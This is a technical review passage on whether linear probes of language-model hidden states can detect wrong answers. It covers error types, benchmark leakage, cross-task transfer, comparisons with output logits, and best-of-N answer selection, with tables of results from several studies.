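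Earlier research found that a model completes a factual sentence in three steps. The early layers add facts about the subject to the hidden states at its name. In the middle layers, attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions, carries these facts to the last token. The upper layers extract the fact that completes the sentence. Cheang and colleagues used the middle step to sort errors. They blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how far the model's probabilities for the next token shifted. They called an error associated if its shift was larger than the average shift for correct answers, and unassociated if it was not.

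Given 12,293 prompts built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, LLaMA-3-8B completed 3,506 correctly and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors. At layer 25, the hidden states of the unassociated errors resembled one another, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, presumably because little besides the shared sentence template had shaped them. The hidden states of the correct answers and of the associated errors varied much more, with an average similarity of about 0.2 within each group, and the two groups overlapped.

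Cheang and colleagues trained separate probes to detect the two kinds of error. Each training set had 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors, and each test set had 200 of each. The table gives the average AUROC over five random splits.

| What the probe reads | LLaMA, associated errors | LLaMA, unassociated errors | Mistral, associated errors | Mistral, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
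| Hidden state at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention from last token to subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |

This contrast partly follows from how the errors were sorted. Unassociated errors are by definition those on which the subject had little influence, so it is unsurprising that a probe can detect them. The results for associated errors are more informative, because the sorting didn't prevent a separate truth signal from distinguishing them from correct answers. Any such signal is weak, but an AUROC of 0.69 is above chance, so "recall" doesn't describe everything the probe reads. Their strongest probe also appears to read the end of the prompt, just before the model answers, rather than the exact answer tokens, where Orgad and colleagues found the clearest signal. A probe on those answer tokens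 might do better on associated errors.

### Signals from the question and signals from the answer

If a probe's score reflects recall, it should depend on information that flows from the question to the answer. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested for this dependence in 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on four question-answering datasets, and found it for only some answers.

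They first trained an ordinary correctness probe. Then they ran each question and answer through the model again, blocking attention from the question's key words from the first layer up to the one the probe reads. In "What is the capital of South Carolina?", the key words are "South Carolina" and "capital". They classed an example as question-anchored if the probe's prediction flipped and answer-anchored if it stayed the same. Blocking attention from randomly chosen question words instead made almost no difference.

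This test defines the two groups, so it can't also prove that there are two mechanisms. A single mechanism of varying strength would also produce some verdicts that flip and others that don't. Luo and colleagues offer three further pieces of evidence:

- Before the blocking test, they estimated how much the flow from question to answer contributed to the probe's decision on each example. The estimates formed two clusters, one near zero and one much higher.
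- They took questions that the model had answered correctly and replaced the subject with the subject of another question, which makes the answer wrong. The probe's verdict flipped far more often in the question-anchored group.
- They deleted the question and ran the answer through the model alone. The probe's scores shifted substantially in the question-anchored group and hardly moved in the other.

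The deletion test is so similar to the blocking test that its result is unsurprising. Swapping the subject is a better check, although examples that flipped once may lie close to the probe's threshold and flip easily. The two clusters are probably the best evidence for separate mechanisms, since they don't depend on the sorting.

The answer-anchored group casts doubt on the premise that the signal concerns correctness. "Columbia" is correct as the capital of South Carolina but wrong as the capital of Ohio. A probe that gives the same score with and without the question can't be measuring whether the answer fits the question, unless the answer repeats the question's content, as long answers often do. It may be detecting the kind of text that the model produces when it guesses. This would fit with Luo and colleagues' findings that answer-anchored examples more often concern obscure subjects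 and that the model gets fewer of them right. A probe that detects guessing can be accurate on average and still fail on lucky guesses and confident mistakes.

Luo and colleagues found that a second probe can predict which group an example belongs to, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.93 for the three models in their main results. They use its predictions to combine two specialised probes, which adds 2 to 4 points of AUROC to the ordinary probe for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Adjusting the attention between question and answer before reading the hidden states adds 3 to 9 points. So understanding the signal better can improve detection, even if we don't yet know exactly what the signal is.

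### Benchmarks that give the answer away

Some probes score well because of how researchers built the test. Many benchmarks supply ready-made true and false answers, and the model being probed did not write the false ones. In HaluEval, for example, ChatGPT generated them. If the false answers are worded differently from the true ones, a probe can learn the wording rather than whether the answer is correct. In the experiments of Orgad and colleagues, the probe instead judged answers that the model itself wrote.

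Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, compared 22 detection methods on six datasets, running all of them on Llama-3.3-70B and a few on eleven other models. Four of the datasets (HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions) place a correct and a false answer in the prompt, so the text can reveal the label. To measure this leak, they built a baseline that compares only the words of the two answers, without using the model. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

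The paper's own probe, DRIFT, reads the changes in the hidden state between several upper layers. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval, but only 0.62 when the test was repeated with answers that the model generated freely. That drop is better evidence of a leak than the word-based baseline. As printed, the baseline's formula compares the false answer with the reference answer and doesn't include the answer being judged, so it is unclear how it ranks two answers to the same question.

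In the two remaining datasets, the answers were freely generated and then labeled. HaluBench covers questions from several fields. RAGTruth contains responses based on supplied documents, and human experts marked the claims that the documents don't support. On HaluBench, DRIFT and the older probe by Azaria and Mitchell both reached 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B, and both averaged 0.88 over the twelve models. On RAGTruth they scored 0.47 and 0.46, no better than guessing.

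Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that benchmark artefacts explain much of the reported progress in detection. The evidence supports this for HaluEval, but the results on the two cleaner datasets are harder to interpret. They write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their results table lists one at 0.39 and another at 0.78. The word-based baseline scores 0.77 on HaluBench in the table, though they describe it as near chance in the text, so some of the 0.91 may come from wording too. They also used only 500 RAGTruth responses and held out a fifth for testing, which left about 400 to train a probe with 49,164 inputs. Orgad and colleagues used 10,000 examples where they could. RAGTruth's expert labels also predate Llama-3.3-70B, so the probes presumably judged text that other models had written.

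RAGTruth has a leak much like the one in the JSON example above. The dataset combines three tasks: answering questions, summarising, and turning structured data into text. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found that 86% of LLaMA-2-7B's responses on the data-to-text task contain unsupported claims, against 52% for questions and 46% for summaries. They built a naive detector that flags every data-to-text response and no others, and it reached an AUROC of 0.71. The reported AUROC was 0.73 to 0.75 for ReDeEP, the leading method at the time, and 0.70 for Azaria and Mitchell's probe.

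When each task was scored separately, ReDeEP's main version got 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 (worse than guessing) on data-to-text. Most of its overall score therefore seems to come from telling the tasks apart. This is easy to do using hidden states, because the data-to-text prompts contain JSON. A linear probe on the last token detected these prompts with an AUROC of 1.0.

A plain linear probe still picks up some signal when the task is held fixed, scoring 0.69 on questions, 0.66 on data-to-text and 0.64 on summaries. These scores suggest that the near-chance results in *PARALLAX* understate what a probe with more training data can do on RAGTruth. But they are well below the 0.80 that the same kind of probe gets on the whole dataset, and even further below the scores above 0.9 that made detection look nearly solved.

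### From one task to another

Orgad and colleagues found that their probes transferred mainly between tasks that need similar skills. Later results differ on how widely probes transfer, partly because the studies test very different kinds of error.

Dubanowska and colleagues report the most pessimistic results. They trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. Five methods, including a linear probe and ReDeEP, had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.55. Detectors trained on one of RAGTruth's three tasks and tested on another did little better, with most AUROCs close to 0.5 and the best at 0.65. ReDeEP does not learn from labels in the usual way, but its settings need tuning, and with settings chosen on RAGTruth it scored 0.50 on another dataset, Dolly. However, these tests concern claims that a supplied text doesn't support, and a model could represent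 such errors quite differently from errors about facts in its own memory.

Probes do better on facts in memory. Levinstein and Herrmann reported in 2024 that truth probes fail when a sentence contains "not", and Bao and colleagues tested whether the probes or the models were responsible. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, in eight Llama models. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar. The probes succeeded on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. The kind of probe made little difference in the better models. Despite the low bar, the trend supports Marks and Tegmark's suggestion that larger models represent truth more uniformly.

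Bao and colleagues also trained probes only on simple statements, such as facts about cities and chemical elements, and applied them to questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, these probes worked on both TriviaQA and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. On MMLU they generally beat probes trained on MMLU itself, which is evidence against the view that each task needs its own probe.

A practical test sampled 20 answers to each TriviaQA question, and 55.3% of the answers were right. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were right. These figures mean it kept about 93% of the right answers but removed only about 35% of the wrong ones. In the break-even condition for retries, t/u is about 5, slightly better than in the earlier hypothetical example, even though the probe had never been trained on a question.

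Statements about things that don't exist are a harder test. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters on true and false statements about city locations, medical treatments and word meanings, and on statements about invented entities, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Common truth probes, which have only the labels "true" and "false", often confidently classified the invented statements as one or the other, even when given a way to abstain. They also did worse on topics outside their training set. A probe with a third label, "neither", did better on both the invented statements and the new topics. A correctness probe also has only two labels, so a high score on a question about something the model has never encountered may be very weak evidence that the model's answer is correct.

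Programs allow a stricter test, because running them against a test suite gives reliable labels. Campos and colleagues had Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b write ten solutions to each problem in LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style problems, and BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that use software libraries. They also had versions of some LiveCodeBench problems in Python, C++ and Java. They trained one set of probes to predict whether a program passes its tests, and another to predict whether the model's own Yes-or-No verdict on the program is right. The table gives the AUROC of an ordinary linear probe.

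| Training data → test data | Program: Qwen | Program: gpt-oss | Verdict: Qwen | Verdict: gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench → same | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| LiveCodeBench → BigCodeBench | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| BigCodeBench → same | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| BigCodeBench → LiveCodeBench | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| One language → same | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
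| One language → another | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Verdict probes fell to chance when the benchmark changed, but the probes for program correctness held up better. For Qwen, a probe trained on LiveCodeBench did almost as well on BigCodeBench as one trained there. Campos and colleagues also trained a probe on the last token of the problem statement, before Qwen had written any code. It reached an AUROC of 0.89, the same as a probe with access to the finished program. The signal that transfers is therefore largely problem difficulty, which can't distinguish between two programs for the same problem. For gpt-oss, however, access to the program raised the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.85.

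Campos and colleagues hoped that a probe confined to the part of the hidden state that controls the verdict would hold up better in new settings. For Qwen's verdicts, this probe scored 0.73 on a new programming language, compared with 0.67 for the ordinary probe. But it had no consistent advantage for gpt-oss, on new benchmarks, or in predicting whether the program itself was correct.

Anyone who deploys a probe will therefore probably need labelled answers from each new task, at least to check whether the probe still works. Better transfer in larger models could reduce this need for short factual questions, where the evidence for better transfer is strongest. There is little evidence of it so far for code or for answers based on supplied documents.

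### Confident and consistent errors

A probe is most likely to miss errors that the model makes confidently and repeatedly. Cheang and colleagues found that the model spread its probability over many possible answers when it made an unassociated error, but concentrated it on a few when it made an associated error or answered correctly. Methods that sample several answers and check whether they agree also struggled with associated errors. This pattern fits the weak results that Orgad and colleagues got for consistently incorrect answers on TriviaQA, but not their better results on other tasks.

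Consistency can be a misleading sign of correctness. One of the detectors that Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested measures how much the hidden states vary across ten sampled answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with a popular myth, it scored 0.27, so reversing its verdicts would have given 0.73. They attribute this to confident myths producing less variation than true answers.

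These errors are also more common on the subjects that people ask about most. Cheang and colleagues divided subjects into three groups by monthly views of their Wikipedia pages. In the least popular group, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated ones. In the most popular group, 52% were correct, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated ones. Filtering out every unassociated error in that group would still leave 14 wrong answers out of every 66, an error rate of 21%. A probe's overall AUROC depends on this mix, so a benchmark full of obscure subjects overstates how well the probe would work on everyday questions.

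The same overlap limits attempts to train a model to decline. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA to refuse 1,000 questions on which it had made unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It refused questions it had previously answered correctly about as often (29.5%). Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for them to only 33%. For associated errors, they recommend checking the answer against an outside source, such as a search engine or a fact-checking system.

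## How much of the signal is already in the output

A probe can track correctness well and still be unnecessary if the model's output carries the same signal. The text of an answer is the least informative part of that output. The probability the model gave to the text adds some information, and the logits for the answers it did not give add more. Orgad and colleagues' probe had a large advantage over the probability of the given answer and the model's own verdict on it on Winobias, but little on trivia. Such an advantage requires hidden states only if the rest of the output can't provide it.

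### Hidden knowledge as a gap in ranking

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define what a model knows by how well it ranks answers. For one question, they collect right answers and plausible wrong ones and give each a score. Then

K = (right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right-wrong pairs).

Average K is close to an AUROC computed within each question and then averaged over questions, so a scoring function that only recognises hard questions does not raise it. A scoring function is external if it uses only the model's token probabilities, and internal if it also uses intermediate computations such as hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal function has a statistically significantly higher average K than every external function. This definition is demanding, because one better external function could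 eliminate the gap.

Gekhman and colleagues tested three external scores. The first is the probability of generating the answer, and the second is that probability adjusted for length. For the third, P(True), they show the model a proposed answer and ask it to reply "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect. They compute the softmax over these two letters only, so P(True) = σ(z_A − z_B), where z_A and z_B are the letters' logits. P(True) therefore ranks answers in the same order as the logit margin z_A − z_B. The internal score comes from a linear probe.

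The researchers ran the comparison on instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. These questions each have a single answer that is hard to guess. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and graded them with a larger model from another family. They added the reference answer when no sample matched it, which happened for 64% of the questions. They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding, pairing each right answer with a wrong one sampled at high temperature so that the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising easy questions.

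The probe had the highest K in all 12 combinations of model and question type. On average, its K was 40% higher than the best external score's (for example, 0.70 compared with 0.50). The gap was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama. P(True) was the best external score every time, so these models judge answers better than they generate them.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus from Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. The candidates included two right answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The generation probability ranked the right answer higher in three of these pairs, P(True) in five, and the probe in all eight. But the probe's scores for the right answers were only 0.47 and 0.08, so a system that withheld every answer scoring below 0.5 would have withheld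 both.

Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Majority vote | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Most probable answer | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Probe | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
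| Probe, with the reference answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

Selecting answers with the probe gains 2.5 points over greedy decoding but only 1.4 over picking the most probable answer. Gemma has the largest gap in ranking but gains least, only half a point over the most probable answer. The ranking measure, K, averages over all pairs, whereas selection helps only if a right answer ranks first. The table omits P(True), the strongest external score, so it can't show that hidden states improve selection.

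The last two rows show a different obstacle. For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was right. On 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it. Gekhman and colleagues treat this as an extreme form of hidden knowledge. It may be, but the right answers in the probe's training set all matched the reference wording exactly, while the wrong ones came from high-temperature sampling. A probe that had partly learned to prefer the reference wording would do well on questions where the researchers added the reference answer by hand.

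### Labels as a confounder

The 40% gap also combines two advantages of the probe: it reads hidden states, and it was trained on 2,000 labelled pairs, while the external scores had no training. A classifier trained on the model's logits would still count as external under the definition, but Gekhman and colleagues did not test one.

An earlier study, *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023), suggests that how much of the signal is in the output depends a good deal on training. It compared linear probes with direct questions to two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. The probes were more accurate on all three datasets, by about one point on BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions, and by 12 to 21 points on CREAK, a set of true and false claims. But after GPT2-XL was fine-tuned on right answers, its direct answers were more accurate than the probe on the original model by 6.9 points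 on SciQ, a set of science questions, and by 4.0 on CREAK. The probe was still 1.7 points more accurate on BoolQ.

Liu and colleagues also examined how the probe and the output disagree. Except on CREAK, the two were rarely confident in opposite answers. Such cases should be common if the model contained a clear verdict that its output contradicted. More often, the output was confidently wrong while the probe was unsure, or each did better on different questions. The researchers attribute much of the probe's advantage to better calibration. On four of the six combinations of model and dataset, averaging the two sets of probabilities beat the probe alone, which would be hard to explain if the probe simply had access to a truth that the output distorts.

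On CREAK, the models' direct answers were right 50% to 51% of the time. Liu and colleagues used one prompt template per experiment and suspected that a better prompt would change this result substantially.

### A model that always answers yes

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) examined a similar failure in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They gave Qwen3-0.6B a list of premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed, YES or NO. The 600 arguments used 30 logical structures, each in 20 topics. Every argument appeared twice, once with its valid conclusion and once with an invalid one made by a single edit, usually a negation. The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was exactly 50%.

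A linear probe trained on 29 of the structures and tested on the remaining one reached an AUROC of 0.964. Villuri and colleagues also computed the logit margin, the logit of YES minus the logit of NO, which separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887 without any training. The probe result therefore looks like a very clear case of hidden knowledge only if it is compared with the model's text and not with its logits.

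An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose three valid conclusions have margins of 3.5, 3.1 and 2.8, and three invalid ones have margins of 2.9, 2.4 and 2.2. All six margins are positive, so the model answers YES every time and is right half the time. Yet if we pair each valid conclusion with each invalid one, the valid conclusion has the larger margin in eight of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.89. Raising the threshold for YES from 0 to 3.0 would make five of the six answers right.

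In the real data, the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold on 29 structures and applied it to the thirtieth, which raised accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%. The fitted threshold was about 2.93, which means the system answers YES only when the probability of YES against NO is above about 95%.

Putting four worked examples in the prompt gave almost the same result, 81.4%. The examples moved the average margin to within 0.01 standard deviations of zero, but the AUROC hardly changed (0.880 before, 0.893 after). They seem to have shifted the threshold much more than they improved the model's logic. Adding examples to the prompt requires neither hidden states nor logits.

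The offset is already 2.6 standard deviations in the base model, before instruction tuning, so it does not come from training on human preferences.

Fitting a threshold requires labelled examples. Placing it at the median margin, so that half of the answers become NO, requires no labels and also gave 81.0% accuracy. This works because exactly half of the conclusions were valid. If 90% were valid, a median threshold would get at least 40% of the answers wrong. The fitted threshold also has to suit the prompt. When Villuri and colleagues applied it to other phrasings, accuracy was 77% to 83% where the offsets were similar and 63% to 75% where they differed by two standard deviations.

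### What remains for the probe

The probe's AUROC is 0.076 higher than the margin's, a lead that Villuri and colleagues call real but thin. The lead looks larger when measured in classification errors. The probe classified 89.8% of the conclusions correctly, against 81.0% for the margin with a fitted threshold, which cuts the error rate nearly in half.

Some of that lead may come from how the false conclusions were built. A probe that saw only the conclusion still reached 0.817, presumably because negating a plausible sentence tends to make it implausible. The probe could learn such cues from its labelled examples, while the margin had no training. The cue almost disappears when the false conclusion uses the same words as the true one but rearranges the roles. On those conclusions, the probe without premises scored 0.592 and the full probe 0.915, so the full probe does pick up something about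 whether the conclusion follows. There is no matching breakdown for the margin, so it is unclear how much of the 0.076 lead comes from detecting whether the conclusion follows.

A text-only method also matched the probe. When the model could reason for up to 2,048 tokens before answering, its accuracy rose to 90.2%. This takes far more computation than a probe but needs no labels.

With larger models from the same family, the probe's advantage shrank.

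| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free text | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, restricted to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUROC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe minus margin | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Accuracy of the margin with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 8B model scored low in free text because it wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 responses. Reading the margin avoids this problem.

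At 4B, the probe gave the right verdict on 52 of the model's 82 errors (63.4%). Its overall accuracy was 95.0%, against the model's 93.2%, so it also got about 30 conclusions wrong that the model had judged correctly. Replacing every answer with the probe's verdict would add about 22 correct answers in 1,200. At 8B, the evidence for any advantage is weak, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.000 to 0.019.

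The task became easy as the models grew, so these results don't show that internal access stops mattering in larger models. The margin scored 0.98, so no probe could beat it by more than 0.02, whatever the hidden states contain. Gekhman and colleagues found much larger gaps in models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, on questions that those models mostly got wrong.

A misplaced threshold can't explain those larger gaps, because K compares answers to the same question, and adding the same constant to every score leaves their order unchanged. Gekhman and colleagues found gaps of 14% to 57%, and the comparable figure here is the probe's relative lead over the margin, which is about 9% at 0.6B and 1% at 8B. The gaps may be larger because factual recall differs from checking an argument. The letters in the P(True) prompt could also have weakened the external score, because Villuri and colleagues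 found that arbitrary labels can severely distort the margin. When they told the 4B model to answer "B" for a supported conclusion and "A" otherwise, the AUROC of its margin fell to 0.03 with one ordering of the options. Any such effect must have been milder for P(True), which uses the more natural "A" for correct and was the best of the three external scores.

The label test was part of a larger experiment with five models, three phrasings, four sets of answer labels and two orders of the options. In the 90 combinations with meaningful labels, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93), and was no better than guessing once the average was more than about two standard deviations from zero. The margin's AUROC varied much less. On Villuri and colleagues' task, changing the wording therefore mostly moves the threshold and leaves the model's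 ability to tell right from wrong intact.

### Three regimes and their remedies

Villuri and colleagues propose using the margin and the probe together to find out why a model's answers are no better than chance. They distinguish three regimes.

| Regime | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A fitted threshold, or worked examples in the prompt |
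| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Access to the hidden states |
| Absent | Low | Low | None |

The all-YES model is mostly a case of miscalibration, with a small amount of concealment. To find a case of absence, Villuri and colleagues wrote a second task, in which an ant makes a series of moves on a grid and the model has to say whether a stated final position is right. Each false position is the true endpoint of another path, so the position alone doesn't show whether the answer is right, and a probe without the moves scored exactly 0.500. On paths of four to six moves, the 0.6B model's margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was almost nothing to recover. On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704. This is the largest lead for any probe in their results and the closest to a case of concealment.

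The remedies in the table assume that the model's computation doesn't change. A prompt that changes it can work in any regime, as the longer reasoning did on the logic task. A model that can't follow six moves silently may well manage if it writes them down. The reversed margin, with an AUROC of 0.03, doesn't fit any of the three regimes. Fitting a threshold can't correct it, but swapping the two answers raises the AUROC to 0.97, using a few labelled examples and no hidden states.

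Using information that isn't visible in the output requires reading the hidden states with a probe or altering them, as Park, Pyun and Jo attempted in 2025 for multiple-choice questions.

### Is the missing value concealed?

In the earlier result from *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, a probe recovered the right answer on 74% of a model's errors, which looks like a strong case of concealment. The prompt in that experiment assigns "apple" to KEY1, continues with hundreds of tokens of filler, assigns "banana" to KEY2, and asks for KEY1. The filler repeats the competing word twelve times. Qwen2.5-3B often answered with a wrong candidate even though the right one was in the prompt. The paper calls such failures procedural hallucinations.

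The 74% figure comes from the easiest of four settings, with 256 tokens of filler. With 512 tokens, it fell to 39%. In a variant that assigns several values to one key and asks for the first, the probe recovered 35% at 256 tokens and 12% at 512. All four results are above chance, but in three settings the probe missed most of the errors. Each probe learned to distinguish about 50 words from roughly 400 examples, so more training data might have helped.

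For every prompt, the study computes the logit of the right value minus the highest logit among the other candidates. With 512 tokens of filler in the KEY1 task, this difference averaged −7.3, which makes the right value roughly 1,400 times less probable than the top alternative. But the difference doesn't show whether the right value ranked second or thirtieth among the 50 candidates. If it usually ranked second, just behind the repeated word, lowering the score of repeated words would fix many errors using the logits alone, and the problem would be miscalibration. The study reports neither the rank of the right value nor any results with corrected logits, so it doesn't show whether this is a case of miscalibration.

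Concealment is harder to establish because the 74% came from a probe on the last layer. At the middle layer, the probe recovered only 8% of the values in the easiest setting. The model computes its logits directly from the last hidden state. Because the vocabulary has far more entries than that state has dimensions, the full list of logits generally determines the state up to its overall scale. Information in the last layer can therefore be missing from a handful of logits but is unlikely to be missing from the full list.

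How many logits are enough probably depends on the task. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured this for models that answer questions about images. They asked each model whether a certain object was in a picture, then trained linear probes to read the object's colour, one of eight, from different parts of the model. For Qwen3-VL-8B, probes reached 85% accuracy from the best hidden state, 84% from a few dozen logits, and 14%, barely above chance, from the logits of the top two answers. When the probe could see only the 20 highest logits for each answer, as many commercial interfaces allow, accuracy fell to between 37% and 48%. Fedzechkina and colleagues did not test whether logits also reveal if an answer is correct, but their results suggest that a two-token margin understates what the output contains, and that a classifier trained on a few dozen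 logits would be a fairer comparison for a probe.

The repair that worked for procedural hallucinations needed no access to the model's internals. Restating the right assignment every 128 tokens raised Qwen's score on the KEY1 task with 1,024 tokens of filler from 0 to 399 out of 400. But this requires knowing in advance which assignment the question will ask about, and it puts the answer close to the question. It also failed for a Llama model in the variant with several values at 2,048 tokens, where accuracy rose only from 0% to 0.3% because the model no longer answered with any of the candidates.

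### Open-ended answers

Villuri and colleagues conclude more broadly that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. Their evidence comes from yes-or-no tasks in models with at most 8 billion parameters. In a yes-or-no task, a single margin covers both possible answers. An open question has no such margin, because the right answer may be one of thousands and the model may never generate it. P(True) is the nearest substitute, and it left a clear gap on factual questions.

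In a test of open-ended generation, models wrote the conclusion of an argument, and two large language models graded the results. A classifier using ten features of the visible text, such as length and format, predicted correctness better than probes on the hidden states. For the 4B model, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.947 on new structures under strict grading, compared with 0.818 for the probe. Adding the hidden states to the ten features did not improve the predictions.

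Villuri and colleagues point out that their models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, and only 5.5% of the answers were correct under strict grading. A classifier can detect such failures from length and format, but these features help much less in distinguishing "Caerleon" from "Blaenavon", or one novelist's name from another. Villuri and colleagues did not run their classifier on TriviaQA or any of the other datasets in the 2024 study. Predicting correctness across questions also does not test the ability to pick out a rare right answer to a single question.

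Their warning about labels applies more directly. When they graded answers by keyword overlap, 15.7% counted as correct, compared with 5.5% under careful judgement. Probes trained on the keyword-based labels partly learned which answers contain the right keywords, so they seemed to detect correctness even on new structures. The text-matching rule behind most of Orgad and colleagues' labels is much safer, because a short name is easier to match than a logical conclusion. For longer answers, a probe's score is unreliable if the grading is unreliable.

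## Choosing among sampled answers

Best-of-N selection means sampling N answers to a question and returning the one that scores highest. Orgad and colleagues' gains on Math and Winobias came from this method, as did Gekhman and colleagues' smaller gains on factual questions. A correctness probe can supply the scores with little extra computation, because the model already computes the hidden states when generating the answers.

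### Three yardsticks

Best-of-N accuracy is hard to interpret without a comparison. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about videos, compares it with the accuracy of random choice, majority vote and an oracle. A useless probe would do as well as random choice. The oracle counts a question as solved if at least one of the N samples is right, so no method of choosing among the samples can beat it.

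If each sample is right with probability p, the oracle solves the question with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) calls coverage. A question that the model gets right 10% of the time has a coverage of 72% with 12 samples and 96% with 30. Coverage also rises when the model is only guessing, since 64 random guesses on a question with four options will almost certainly include the right one. A large gap between random choice and the oracle therefore shows that the samples include right answers, but not that a probe could use the hidden states to identify them.

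### Why a high AUROC can be worthless

Suppose half of the questions are easy, with 90% of the sampled answers right, and half are hard, with 10% right. A probe that detects only difficulty gives every answer to an easy question the same high score and every answer to a hard question the same low score.

The AUROC is the probability that a right answer drawn at random from the whole set scores higher than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. The right answer comes from an easy question 90% of the time, and the wrong one comes from a hard question 90% of the time. In 81% of pairs both are true, and the right answer scores higher. In another 18%, the two answers come from questions of the same kind and tie. The AUROC is therefore 0.81 + 0.18/2 = 0.90.

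But all the answers to any one question have the same score, so choosing by probe score is the same as choosing at random. Accuracy stays at 50%, while the oracle would reach 86% with 12 samples. The 0.90 is a pooled AUROC, which compares answers across questions. Selection depends on the within-question AUROC, which is 0.5 here because it compares right answers only with wrong answers to the same question.

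According to *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), success on a question depends on the share of samples that are right and on how the scores of right and wrong answers to that question are distributed. The upper ends of the two distributions matter most, because selection succeeds only if the best-scoring right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

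Scoring the right answer above every wrong one is harder than scoring it above a single wrong one. Suppose one of 12 answers is right, and the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same variance. With a within-question AUROC of 0.95, the right answer scores highest about 74% of the time. With an AUROC of 0.65, it scores highest about 18% of the time, compared with 8% by chance.

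### A probe that loses to the vote

Yuan and colleagues found a gap of this kind in practice. They had models solve mathematics problems step by step and trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token of each solution. They trained it on one greedy solution to each of 100 problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. On Qwen2.5-3B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.956 on 200 other problems. The AUROC was 0.82 for agreement among five samples, 0.72 for P(True) and 0.67 for the model's stated confidence.

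They then sampled up to 12 solutions per problem and kept the one the probe rated least likely to be wrong. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Model and number of samples | Greedy | Random | Majority vote | Probe | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, 3 | 60 | 59 | 63 | 58 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 8 | 60 | 60 | 67 | 63 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 12 | 60 | 56 | 75 | 62 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 3 | 70 | 71 | 71 | 71 | 84 |
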